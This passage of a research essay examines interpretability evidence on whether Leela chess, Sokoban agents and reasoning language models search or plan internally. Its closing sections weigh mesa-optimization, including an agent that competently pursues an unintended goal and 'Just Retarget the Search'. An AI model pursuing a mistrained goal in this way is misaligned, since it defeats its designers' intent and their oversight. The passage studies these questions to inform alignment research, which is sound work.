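The changes in the table could come from a search that visits one branch at a time. Leela would evaluate the sacrifice, then the queen check, find that White wins the queen, return to the sacrifice, try the rook move, and return to the sacrifice again.

However, the lens shows only a first move, so the table gives no evidence that layer 9 had computed what follows the queen check. The two returns to the sacrifice are also hard to reconcile with the simplest kind of search, because a depth-first program like the one in the fourteen-position example visits each first move once and never goes back to one it has rejected. Returning to the sacrifice would take a search that revisits its branches, as Leela's external search program does, and this would use even more of the network's few layers.

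Successive heuristics can produce the same sequence. Suppose each layer adds a bonus or a penalty to every move at once, based on some general feature. The table gives invented running totals for four moves.

| Feature added | Capture | Queen check | Sacrifice | Rook move | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captures win material | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capture |
| Checks are forcing | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Queen check |
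| White can take the queen | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Sacrifice |
| Rooks belong near the enemy king | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Rook move |
| A rook can follow up the sacrifice | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | Sacrifice |

The sacrifice regains the lead even though the procedure never examines branches one after another. Sandmann and colleagues also interpret the sequence as a progression through increasingly complex chess heuristics. They attribute the preference for the queen check to a learned rule that such checks tend to matter.

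The preference for the rook move at layer 12 may have another cause. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the move could pin White's h-pawn and threaten the king. But rook to h6 is also the mating move of the winning line, played two moves too early. If Leela represents h6 as the square of a future rook move, a lens that cuts the computation short could produce a high score for playing the move at once. The change in the leading move would then be a side effect of look-ahead along a single line.

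A probe could distinguish these explanations if its targets changed with the move the lens ranks first at each layer. For each layer, a researcher would play that move on the board, record the reply and follow-up that the full network then chooses, and train the probe to read those moves from the same layer during the original pass. If Leela searches branch by branch, White's capture of the queen should become readable around layers 9 and 10, when the queen check leads, and disrupting that representation there should keep the check in the lead at layer 11. If the layers apply successive heuristics, the moves after the queen check should be no easier to read at those layers than at others, and no easier than the moves after a first move that never led at any layer.

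The probes that Sandmann and colleagues trained can't show whether the represented line changes from layer to layer, because at every layer they predict the third move of the winning line, whichever first move that layer prefers. Until someone runs the test, successive heuristics are the better explanation for Leela, since they account for the returns without requiring a search, for which the network has little depth.

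### Reading a plan off a Sokoban board

A changing line is easier to see in a Sokoban network, because the network runs the same layers at every tick and researchers can draw its plan on the board. In the version of Sokoban that Bush and colleagues studied, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable.

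The team trained the agent by model-free reinforcement learning. It learned from rewards alone and had no simulator of the game to try out moves in. Each of its three recurrent layers keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

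Each probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. The probes did far better than ones that read the board itself, and giving them the neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Like the chess probes, these probes learned from the agent's later actions. But an arrow means the same thing on every route, so they can also decode a route that the agent later abandons. They still give only one direction per square, so they can't show two conflicting plans for a box on the same square.

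In one example, the arrows first take a box along a short route that is blocked, then change to a longer route that works. In another, the plan switches a box from one target to another. Further examples show routes growing forward from a box or backward from a target. Bush and colleagues take the first two as signs that the agent evaluates its plan and revises it. This is plausible, but the team selected the examples, and a sequence of decoded plans does not show what made the route change.

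The same problem limits a much-discussed result on Sudoku. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a small recurrent network and claims that it excels at tasks that need extensive search and backtracking, including very hard Sudoku puzzles. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) decodes grids from the network's intermediate cycles but describes them as "observational sanity checks rather than causal evidence", so the grids can't establish that the network tries digits and takes them back.

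### What extra thinking time adds

Bush and colleagues also tracked the decoded plan over the 15 extra ticks that the agent gained by standing still. On average over 1,000 levels, the plan came to predict more accurately what the agent later did. All three readings predict some improvement, because even a rollout that never revised its earlier steps would become more accurate as it filled in the rest of the route.

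In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent of the same design for longer. Giving it six thinking steps at the start, during which it receives the same board repeatedly and does not move, raised its success rate by 4.7%. Giving it more than 16 steps lowered the rate slightly.

Extra time helped more on levels with longer optimal solutions, but the benefit did not correlate with the number of positions that A* had to examine. A* is a standard search algorithm that always extends the most promising partial solution first. If the network used the extra time to reject branches, the time should help most on levels with many branches to reject. A benefit that grows with solution length instead suggests that the network needs time to extend its plan to the end. This is only moderate evidence, because a learned search might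 choose what to examine very differently from A*.

Some of the gain comes from avoiding early mistakes. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, its attempts without that time put the first box on a target about four steps too soon, which probably blocked the rest of the solution.

The agent had also learned to take extra time. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. On hard levels, the decoded plan was worse when such a circle began than at comparable moments. Its F1 score, a measure of the probe's accuracy, was 51% against 68%. The plan then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60, and grew faster, by about two squares per step against 1.4. When the team forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

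Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had decoded plans that changed, including one that first took a box down and right and later took it by another route. But they found no two plans present at the same time, and no mechanism for comparing plans. In later work on the same network, they found both simultaneous plans and a mechanism for comparing them.

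### Steering the agent onto the longer route

But the decoded arrows first have to control what the agent does. Bush and colleagues tested this on 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and on 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route.

A probe has a direction in the activations for each of its answers. The team added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the right arrow to the first square of the long route. They counted a trial as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with directions from random probes.

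| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results vary widely between probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained probes do much better on average in every layer. The team marked only the start of the long route, and in their examples the network filled in the rest of the plan. The network therefore extends its plan from whatever fragments are present.

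The researchers erased the short route themselves, so the experiment does not show that the network can reject a route unaided. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues is more informative on this. When they forced a poor plan on their agent and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

### How the network builds a route

The later study, by Taufeeque and colleagues, explains how such a revision works. Their network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In many channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. The team calls these path channels, and they can be read without a probe.

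There are 59 path channels for boxes and the agent. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Some path channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others hold moves ten to fifty steps ahead, so a square can store two pushes in different directions if they happen at different times.

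The network builds a route in three stages.

1. The first layers mark squares next to the boxes and the targets as possible starts and ends of routes.
2. Small grids of weights, which the team calls plan extension kernels, copy a high value from one square to the next in the channel's direction. One set works forward from the boxes and another backward from the targets. Further kernels pass the value to a channel for a different direction, which makes the route turn. They are weaker, so a route goes straight on for as long as it can.
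3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop the route from growing through them.

Each kernel reaches only one square further, so the available time limits how long a route can be. This explains why extra ticks help, especially on long solutions. The values also fade with distance. In the 2024 study, the agent failed on large, simple levels where the route only zigzags if they were 16 by 16 squares or larger, however many extra ticks it had. In the later study, multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the agent solve these levels up to 25 by 25.

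### How it takes a route back

The kernels that extend a route also remove it. They copy values in both directions along the path, so a negative value at a dead end spreads back towards the start. In a made-up example, each square of a route has the value 1 and the wall at the end has −1. At each tick, each square adds the value of the next square towards the wall to its own, and the result is limited to the range from −1 to 1.

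| Tick | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If square 1 is a junction where another direction has the value 0.4, that direction becomes the stronger one at tick 5, and the route starts to grow along it.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a 20-by-20 level. The route growing backward from the target reached a junction, where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight, hit a wall, turned there and hit a second wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the route as far as the first junction. The route then switched to the turn at that junction and joined the route coming from the box.

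To test the explanation, the team made the values near the second wall positive. The network no longer backed out, and instead tried to connect its routes straight through the wall. The team repeated the intervention on 512 levels, at moments when a square's value in the plan had dropped by more than half just after a neighbouring value turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The team attributes the lower figure partly to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as choosing between two open routes.

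### Two routes at once

That choice uses what the team calls a winner-takes-all mechanism. In the short-term channels, the values for different directions on the same square suppress one another, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains.

In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. The network represents both routes at the start, with similar values. Within the next two steps, the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When the team cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. A probe that reads the plan after the first few steps would find one route, although the network initially represented two.

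The network also does something like scoring, since it keeps the route with the higher value. But the value mainly reflects how quickly and strongly the pieces of a route joined up. The team showed this with a level that had a 13-square route and a 7-square route. When they started the network with two squares missing from each route, it chose the longer one. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter one. Normally the shorter route connects first, so the network usually picks the shortest path without having a number for its length.

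### Backtracking search or repair of one plan

Taufeeque and colleagues call the removal of a blocked route a form of backtracking, which is accurate in a limited sense. A maze-solving program that backtracks follows a path to a dead end, returns to the last junction and tries another way, and the Sokoban network does the same on the 20 by 20 level. The negative values also serve as a temporary record of what has failed.

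Unlike the depth-first game search described earlier, the network stores neither a list of untried moves nor a best score so far. The kernels keep producing the alternative at the junction, and it replaces the first route once that route has weakened and no longer suppresses it. The network drops the first route because a wall blocks it, without comparing its outcome with another route's. Most of the plan stays in place during the change, including the other boxes' routes and the stretch between the target and the junction.

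The evidence therefore fits repairing one plan better than searching through complete alternatives. The network keeps a single plan for the level, extends it in many places at once, removes the parts that fail and regrows them differently. Where two routes are open, it briefly holds both and then keeps the stronger one. Choosing between candidates by score in this way meets the definition of search on a small scale.

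The account leaves some behaviour unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box, switches to a second and then returns to the first to save steps, and the team doesn't know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change its plan for no apparent reason. The team found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks it trained independently, but all five have the same architecture and play the same game.

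Sokoban is also unusually suited to this planning method. A push changes little on the board, so the network can represent many routes on one grid and correct them square by square. In chess, each move changes what the other pieces can do, and Leela would have to correct its line within a single pass.

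## Whether the evaluation of the line decides the move

The Sokoban agents usually follow the route they represent, and they change course when researchers edit that representation. Leela sometimes represents a winning line but plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call such positions forgotten puzzles because an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not.

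These positions are relevant to the third difference between the readings, because verification and search require that a judgement of the line decides the move, while a continuation involves no such judgement.

### What is left of the line

The 8,648 forgotten puzzles passed filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, except that Leela fails to solve these puzzles. It would still finish the combination if someone else played the first move.

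On puzzles that Leela fails to solve, a probe can still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on those it solves. Part of the gap probably comes from the positions, since probes on a network with random weights also do worse on the unsolved puzzles. Zeroing the link in attention head L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's lowers the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them, zeroing that link has a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 together.

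Sandmann and colleagues also estimated how often the line is present and how often Leela needs it. They counted the line as present if patching the third move's square hurt the winning move more than 95% of patches to a random square did, which was true in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test. In the 2,068 of these where the winning move still led after layer 13, the second-to-last layer, they cut the link in L12H12. The winning move lost its lead in 29.9% of cases, against 5.8% when they cut the strongest other link in the head. Cutting the matching link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for the control. The 29.9% and 44.4% are lower bounds on how often Leela needs the line, because the information may also travel by other routes.

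So the line often helps to put the winning move first in the later layers, and then Leela plays something else.

### How the winning move gets lost

In one forgotten puzzle, White can sacrifice the queen on c8 and mate on the back rank. The table gives the logit lens probabilities at several layers.

| Read after | Queen takes on c8 | Queen takes on a7 | Rook takes on e6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 73% | 3% | 8% |
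| Layer 9 | 32% | 5% | 29% |
| Layer 11 | 58% | 5% | 20% |
| Layer 13 | 54% | 23% | 3% |
| Full network | 29% | 64% | 0% |

The sacrifice is the top-ranked move from layer 3 to layer 13. The last layer instead ranks a capture on a7 first, after which the chess program Stockfish evaluates White as more than four pawns behind. In another puzzle, the probability of a rook sacrifice falls from 88% at layer 10 to 12% at the end, and two rook moves that keep the material end up more likely. Stockfish rates both as roughly level, so Leela misses the win but still gets a playable position.

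In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead.

In 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move is still ranked first after layer 13, and the last layer alone displaces it. A check that rejected the line in that layer would leave little room for new computation.

Leela was not trained to do this. In the forgotten puzzles, the training search gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average and ranked it first 99.4% of the time. The policy after layer 13 was closer to the search's target than the final policy was in 77.5% of these puzzles. In the puzzles that Leela solves, the final policy was closer more than 90% of the time, although selecting puzzles that the final output gets right favours the last layer.

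### The value output prefers the right move, one position later

Leela's value output seems to identify the win when the network is given the position after the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the positions after the candidate moves, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles its value output favoured the position after the winning move. In the queen sacrifice above, it gives White a 100% chance of winning after the capture on c8 and 0.3% after the capture on a7.

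Each of these evaluations is a separate pass through the network, with the first move already on the board. They show that Leela can judge the position after the sacrifice, but not that it did so while choosing its move. They therefore don't establish that Leela found the line winning and ignored the result.

At the puzzle position itself, the value output gives a mean win probability of only 21.6%, with 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the winning move the mean win probability is 75.6%. A network that searched one move ahead would value a position by its best move,

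$$V(s) = \max_m V(s_m)$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$ and every value is from the point of view of the player to move at $s$. On the forgotten puzzles this would give at least 75.6% on average. Sandmann and colleagues instead compared the value output with an average over all moves, weighted by Leela's own policy:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s_m)$$

This comes to 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that Leela outputs directly. The winning move contributes 12.8 of the 23 points, because the policy gives it a 16.9% probability and it wins about three times in four. Most of the rest comes from moves that draw or nearly draw.

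The final value output therefore behaves as if Leela will play its usual mixture of moves, including the bad ones. The same formula may explain the "or" pattern that Jenner described to Filan, in which disabling one of two mates left the evaluation high. A weighted average also stays high if the policy shifts its weight to the remaining mate, so no part of the network has to take a maximum.

This evidence is limited because the policy and value outputs are computed from the same final activations. Whatever suppresses the sacrifice in the last layer could also suppress a favourable evaluation that an earlier layer might have held. Applying the lens to the value output as well as the policy would help test this. If the win probability rose while the sacrifice was the top move and fell at the end, that would suggest a favourable evaluation had formed and then been lost.

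In Leela's external search program, by contrast, the evaluation does decide the move. When limited to one position, the program plays the policy's first choice and fails every forgotten puzzle by construction. It solves 53.7% of them with eight positions and 97.8% with 800.

### A check that rejects the line, or a general caution

The late change could be verification. The last layers run after L12H12 has carried the third move's information back, which is when a check would have to act. An imperfect check will also reject some good lines, as in the earlier arithmetic, where it rejected seven correct proposals in a hundred positions. Forgotten puzzles are by definition cases in which a correct move lost out to another, so a useful check could have produced them.

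Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a learned preference for safe play. They measured this preference with evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, an older version of the program whose formulas people wrote by hand. For a term $c$, such as the safety of the player's own king, the preference of layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

which is the average change in the term if one picks moves with that layer's probabilities. Over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers put increasing weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

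They then intervened on the preference. For each term, they computed the direction in Leela's activations that most increases the full network's preference for that term, averaged over ordinary positions. They added a multiple of that direction to all 64 squares. The best setting, applied after layer 13, pushed against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, though they had not tuned it on those. Random directions of the same size did much less.

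The steering result shows that a general preference is strong enough to cause most of the failures. It is weaker evidence against a check of the line than it first appears, because checking a sacrifice would also have to consider the opponent's threats. Steering against concern for those threats might disable an overly pessimistic check just as effectively as it would a general caution.

Other details favour the general-caution explanation. The direction was the same in every puzzle and on every square, so it contained no information about any particular line. The late shift towards safety also appears on average in ordinary positions, most of which offer no sacrifice to reject. Steering works almost as well from layer 2, long before the look-ahead heads act. In the puzzles recovered this way, the winning move's probability stays close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about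 three quarters of the gain in log odds arises in the last layer, as expected if early steering weakens a standing preference that takes effect at the end. Lin and colleagues, who studied a newer Leela network, also found it too cautious about an immediate mate.

The steering may simply make Leela favor captures and checks, which solve most puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that terms that better separate such moves from others do tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles, though three of the four safety terms worked better than this relation predicts. But a preference for captures would also be a general one, so this explanation wouldn't support the view that Leela checks the line.

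On balance, the late override looks much more like general caution than an evaluation of the line. To test this further, a researcher could alter the board for each forgotten sacrifice so that the sacrifice fails several moves later, then measure how far the last layer lowers the move in each version. The layer should lower the failing sacrifice much more if the override depends on evaluating the line, and both about equally if it reflects general caution.

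This also affects how much we should expect look-ahead to matter in puzzles that Leela solves. The line's support may be one of several contributions to a move's score, large enough to decide the move in some positions but not in others. That is compatible with verification and search, as long as the contribution depends on whether the line is good.

### Written reasoning, where the branches are visible

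With Leela, researchers have to infer both which branches the network considers and how it uses them. Reasoning language models write out their deliberations before they answer, so researchers can read which moves they considered. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those moves influence the model's choice.

The study used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is less common online than chess, so a model is less likely to rely on memory. Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games. The team analysed the 14 models whose complete reasoning they could obtain, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-OSS, which gave 9,696 written deliberations. GPT-5 turned each text into a tree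 of the moves it explicitly considered. On 140 texts that a person had also transcribed, GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly 75% of the time, and most of the errors were small.

The deepest line in each deliberation's tree averaged 1.78 moves across models, while earlier work had inferred four to six for human players. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but depth made no significant difference after controlling for breadth.

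To find out how the trees related to the choices, Chen and colleagues fitted several simple decision rules to each model's moves. All of them scored positions with a formula that counts partial rows of pieces, and they differed in which positions they scored:

- The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and passes the scores back, taking the best for the player and the worst at the opponent's turn.
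- The myopic rule scores only the position right after each first move and ignores everything deeper.
- The discount rule mixes the two, with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 on the deeper positions.

The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule in 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule in 512. The fitted $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. Because the scoring formula came from research on human players and might suit shallow positions better than deep ones, the team repeated the fits with a generic set of features. The myopic rule still predicted better for every model, although $\gamma$ stayed above zero for three of them, with a maximum of 0.44.

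These rules only describe a correlation, so the team also removed some paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again immediately from the shortened text. They always removed the final decision, but removing it alone changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows, for each model, the share of turns in which the move changed after further edits.

| Further edit | To the branch of the chosen move | To the largest other branch |
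|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Put back paragraphs that mention only the first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also put back paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing the chosen branch from the written reasoning often changes the move, so the reasoning does matter. But the paragraphs about the first move are enough on their own to restore the original move in nearly every case. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep look-ahead without acting on it.

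The editing experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that. A model might follow a line for several moves, find that it wins, and then write a short paragraph saying that the first move is strong. That paragraph would go back into the text because it mentions only the first move. The deeper moves could then have decided the choice through this evaluation, even though removing them afterwards would change nothing. A sequential search does the same when it discards a line and keeps its score.

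The fitted rules are better evidence, because a move chosen by evaluating deep positions should follow the scores passed back from them. But those scores come from the team's formula, not the model's judgement, so a model that misjudged the ends of its lines and acted on those judgements could look as if it had ignored them. Still, the result held for every model and both sets of features, and I would expect misjudged lines to leave some trace in $\gamma$. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may use their deeper lines more.

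A myopic model that lists six first moves, scores the position after each and plays the best has still searched, though only one move deep. The study casts doubt on whether the moves after the first affect the choice. The forgotten puzzles raise the same doubt about Leela, whose late preferences concern a move's immediate effect on the board.

### Changing only the verdict

Testing whether the evaluation of a line decides the move requires changing how the network evaluates the line's outcome without changing the line's moves. The available experiments change more than that. Cruz's comes closest, because corrupting the squares of one line often led Leela to pick the alternative. But activations from an altered board carry every difference between the two boards, including which moves are likely, so Leela could switch because the continuation became less plausible, even if it never evaluated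 the line as bad.

In written reasoning, the edit is simple. The experimenter would change only the ending of a deep line from a win to a loss and remove any later paragraph that repeats the original verdict. If the model then chooses another move, it was using the outcome.

The experimenter first has to find how Leela represents its evaluation of the line. The earlier example of the black bishop on d2 suggests a way, because the bishop can block the mate while leaving every move of the line legal. From many pairs of positions with and without such a blocking piece, a probe could learn the difference in activations between a line that works and the same line when it fails. The experimenter would then reverse that difference and use the existing probe to check that the third move can still be decoded.

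Changing the evaluation of the line from a win to a loss should make a network that checks its line drop the first move, but should not affect a network that merely follows the line. If Leela compares several lines, changing the evaluation of a second line should also affect its choice of move, even if the evaluation of the first stays the same. The experimenter should read the policy after layer 13 as well as at the end, since the later layers' preference for cautious moves could hide a switch in either direction.

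The reverse change, from a loss to a win, would be more convincing. Almost any damage to the activations can make a network miss a good sacrifice, but damage alone is a much weaker explanation for why a network would begin to play a particular bad one.

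## Which reading supports concern about mesa-optimization

If an experimenter changed Leela's evaluation of a line and the network then chose a different move, this would show that Leela judges lines, but not that it is a mesa-optimizer. Under the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, a mesa-optimizer must search a space of options, such as moves or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

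These conditions concern how a system computes, so a system cannot meet them through good results alone. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. Hubinger told Filan (2021) that the definition is "very mechanistic" and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative. Someone who takes that stance treats a system as having goals whenever this helps predict what it does.

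### The readings against the definition

| Reading | A space of options | Selection by score | An objective represented inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rollout | No, only one line | No, the network never scores the line | No |
| Verification | Hardly, one line and at most a fallback move | Weakly, and only with a fallback | Open |
| Sequential tree search | Yes | Yes | Open |

Selecting by score does not by itself make a greedy rollout an optimizer. Leela's policy gives every legal move a probability and the network plays the highest, but an image classifier chooses its label the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) uses the classifier to show how hard optimization is to define. The classifier narrows a vast range of possible images to one label, yet few people would call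 this the worrying kind of optimization. In a greedy rollout, the probabilities come straight from the position, and the network never works out what the other moves would lead to.

Verification is a borderline case, because the network has a second option to fall back on but has barely evaluated it. Jenner and colleagues avoided the word "search" partly because of this case. Jenner's post about the work describes a network that evaluates one promising line and, if the line is bad, uses a heuristic to pick a "safe" move instead. He thinks this arguably isn't search.

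Tree search gives the most support to concern about mesa-optimization because it has a set of options and selects among them, whether it visits the branches one at a time or all at once. Researchers would still need to identify its objective.

### Why the objective needs its own evidence

A tree search needs a score at the end of each line, but the scores need not come from a single objective. Suppose two networks each compare line A, which leaves the enemy king exposed, with line B, which wins a pawn. The first might estimate the chance of winning from each final position, get 0.8 and 0.6, and choose A. The second might also choose A, because a circuit for exposed kings adds 2 points to A and an unrelated circuit for material adds 1 point to B. Both networks have searched, but only the first has something like a representation of winning. In the second, training has adjusted separate bonuses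 until the totals usually favour the winning move.

Jenner expected Leela to be closer to the second network. He writes that any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and that Leela could search without explicitly representing the objective of winning.

Strong play doesn't help decide between the three readings. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which the system uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its behaviour. Every system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective is just to behave like a bottle cap. Leela's behaviour fits the objective of winning at chess, and would under all three readings.

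Leela's value output estimates the result of the game, but no experiment has shown that the middle layers use such an estimate to compare lines. The general caution that makes Leela abandon some winning lines also suggests that several separate preferences feed into a move's score.

A more direct test would change only the objective. Suppose researchers found a representation that seemed to encode Leela's objective and edited it so that a draw counted as the best result. If the rest of Leela's computation is directed at that objective, Leela should start to find forced draws about as skilfully as it used to find wins. If it merely played worse, the edit would have damaged some of its chess knowledge.

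### Whether the Sokoban network has an objective

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues make the boldest recent claim, calling the Sokoban network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for a 2026 machine learning conference. They base this on three parts they identified in the network: its plans, a model of how one push leads to the next, and "sort of a value function", by which they mean the competition between directions on the same square.

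Their definitions are looser than the one from 2019. They define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, and a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. Neither definition requires the network to represent its objective explicitly.

The network comes closest to representing a goal explicitly when it marks the target squares in its first layers and builds routes backward from them. These marks specify the goal's location, much as a coordinate specifies the destination for the A* algorithm. If an experimenter added a false target mark to an empty square, the network would presumably plan a route to it.

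The network represents what it should achieve at a target much less explicitly. In training, the agent gained 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues have not found a component that takes a whole plan and computes this total or anything close to it. The network also chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one when both were nearly complete, which suggests that it does not compare step penalties.

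Pruning doesn't provide the missing objective either. Any route that hits a wall fades because it is impossible, not because another plan would be better.

The network represents where its goal is, but the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be spread over many fixed weights. To make the agent keep boxes away from the targets, a researcher would probably have to change the kernels. The network is therefore a planner without a represented objective under the strict definition, and a small mesa-optimizer under the looser one. The choice of definition mainly affects what one hopes or fears from such a system.

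### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The fear is that a system will keep its skill in a new situation while pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. They then imagine mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. An agent that has learned to search for routes to red things will find efficient routes to the wrong objects, even in mazes it has never encountered. An agent that has only memorized turns will get lost, which is a less dangerous failure.

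Search matters here because it carries skill into unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training would favour it. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining possibilities in half. Training has $P$ bits to spend and must prepare the network for $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of search for itself whenever it runs. Each situation then receives

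$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 20x$, and compare a network that does no search with one that does 30 bits.

| Kinds of situation | No search | 30 bits of search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits | 70 bits |
| 100 | 10 bits | 34 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 30.4 bits |

With these numbers, search is worthwhile once there are more than 20 kinds of situation, because the training effort is divided among all of them, while the network can use its full search on whichever one it faces.

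Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and chess shows two of its limits. First, chess positions are extremely varied but share many patterns, so one good heuristic helps in thousands of positions. Second, $x$ has a ceiling, which for Leela is the work that 15 layers can do. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless suggested in 2019 that a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. Leela learned from the results of a tree search, so it isn't quite the case they had in mind. The look-ahead that researchers have found in it so far neither confirms nor refutes their suggestion.

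### Redirecting a search

If a trained network did contain a search with a separate objective, researchers might be able to replace the objective. Wentworth, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept for whatever it ought to pursue, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the search process inside the network.
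3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

If the strategy worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem of getting a mesa-optimizer's own objective to match its training objective. People would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth does not think the strategy is robust enough for a superintelligence. It assumes that the network has usable concepts of the things people care about and that it runs a search general enough to accept a new target. *The pointer resolution problem* questions the first assumption because such concepts may exist in the network and still be very fuzzy.

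In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the assumption about search. A network can't consider 10<sup>100</sup> plans with only 10<sup>15</sup> operations. It might choose the best of ten plans, or a million, but then most of the optimization happens in proposing those plans, and redirecting the final choice may not change much.

A chess example shows how strong this objection is. Picking one of 27,000 three-move lines takes about 15 bits. Suppose Leela's heuristics narrow these to two lines and the network then compares them. The heuristics supply almost 14 of the bits, and the comparison supplies one. If a researcher redirected the comparison towards a draw, Leela would play the more likely draw of two lines selected for looking like wins.

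Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own heuristics. If one ignores the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit becomes a rough guide to which paths are promising, and this works for any start and destination. He also argued that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal, so they would still work if the goal changed. He gave people as an example, since they can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks.

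Another commenter answered with the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search procedure would work for a new goal, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But its rules for recognising promising positions and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use, because both are about winning. Shah eventually agreed that a network could plausibly contain a general search that calls itself on smaller problems, and he saw no strong reason why redirecting it would fail. He still expected real systems to be much more closely fitted to the tasks they had trained on.

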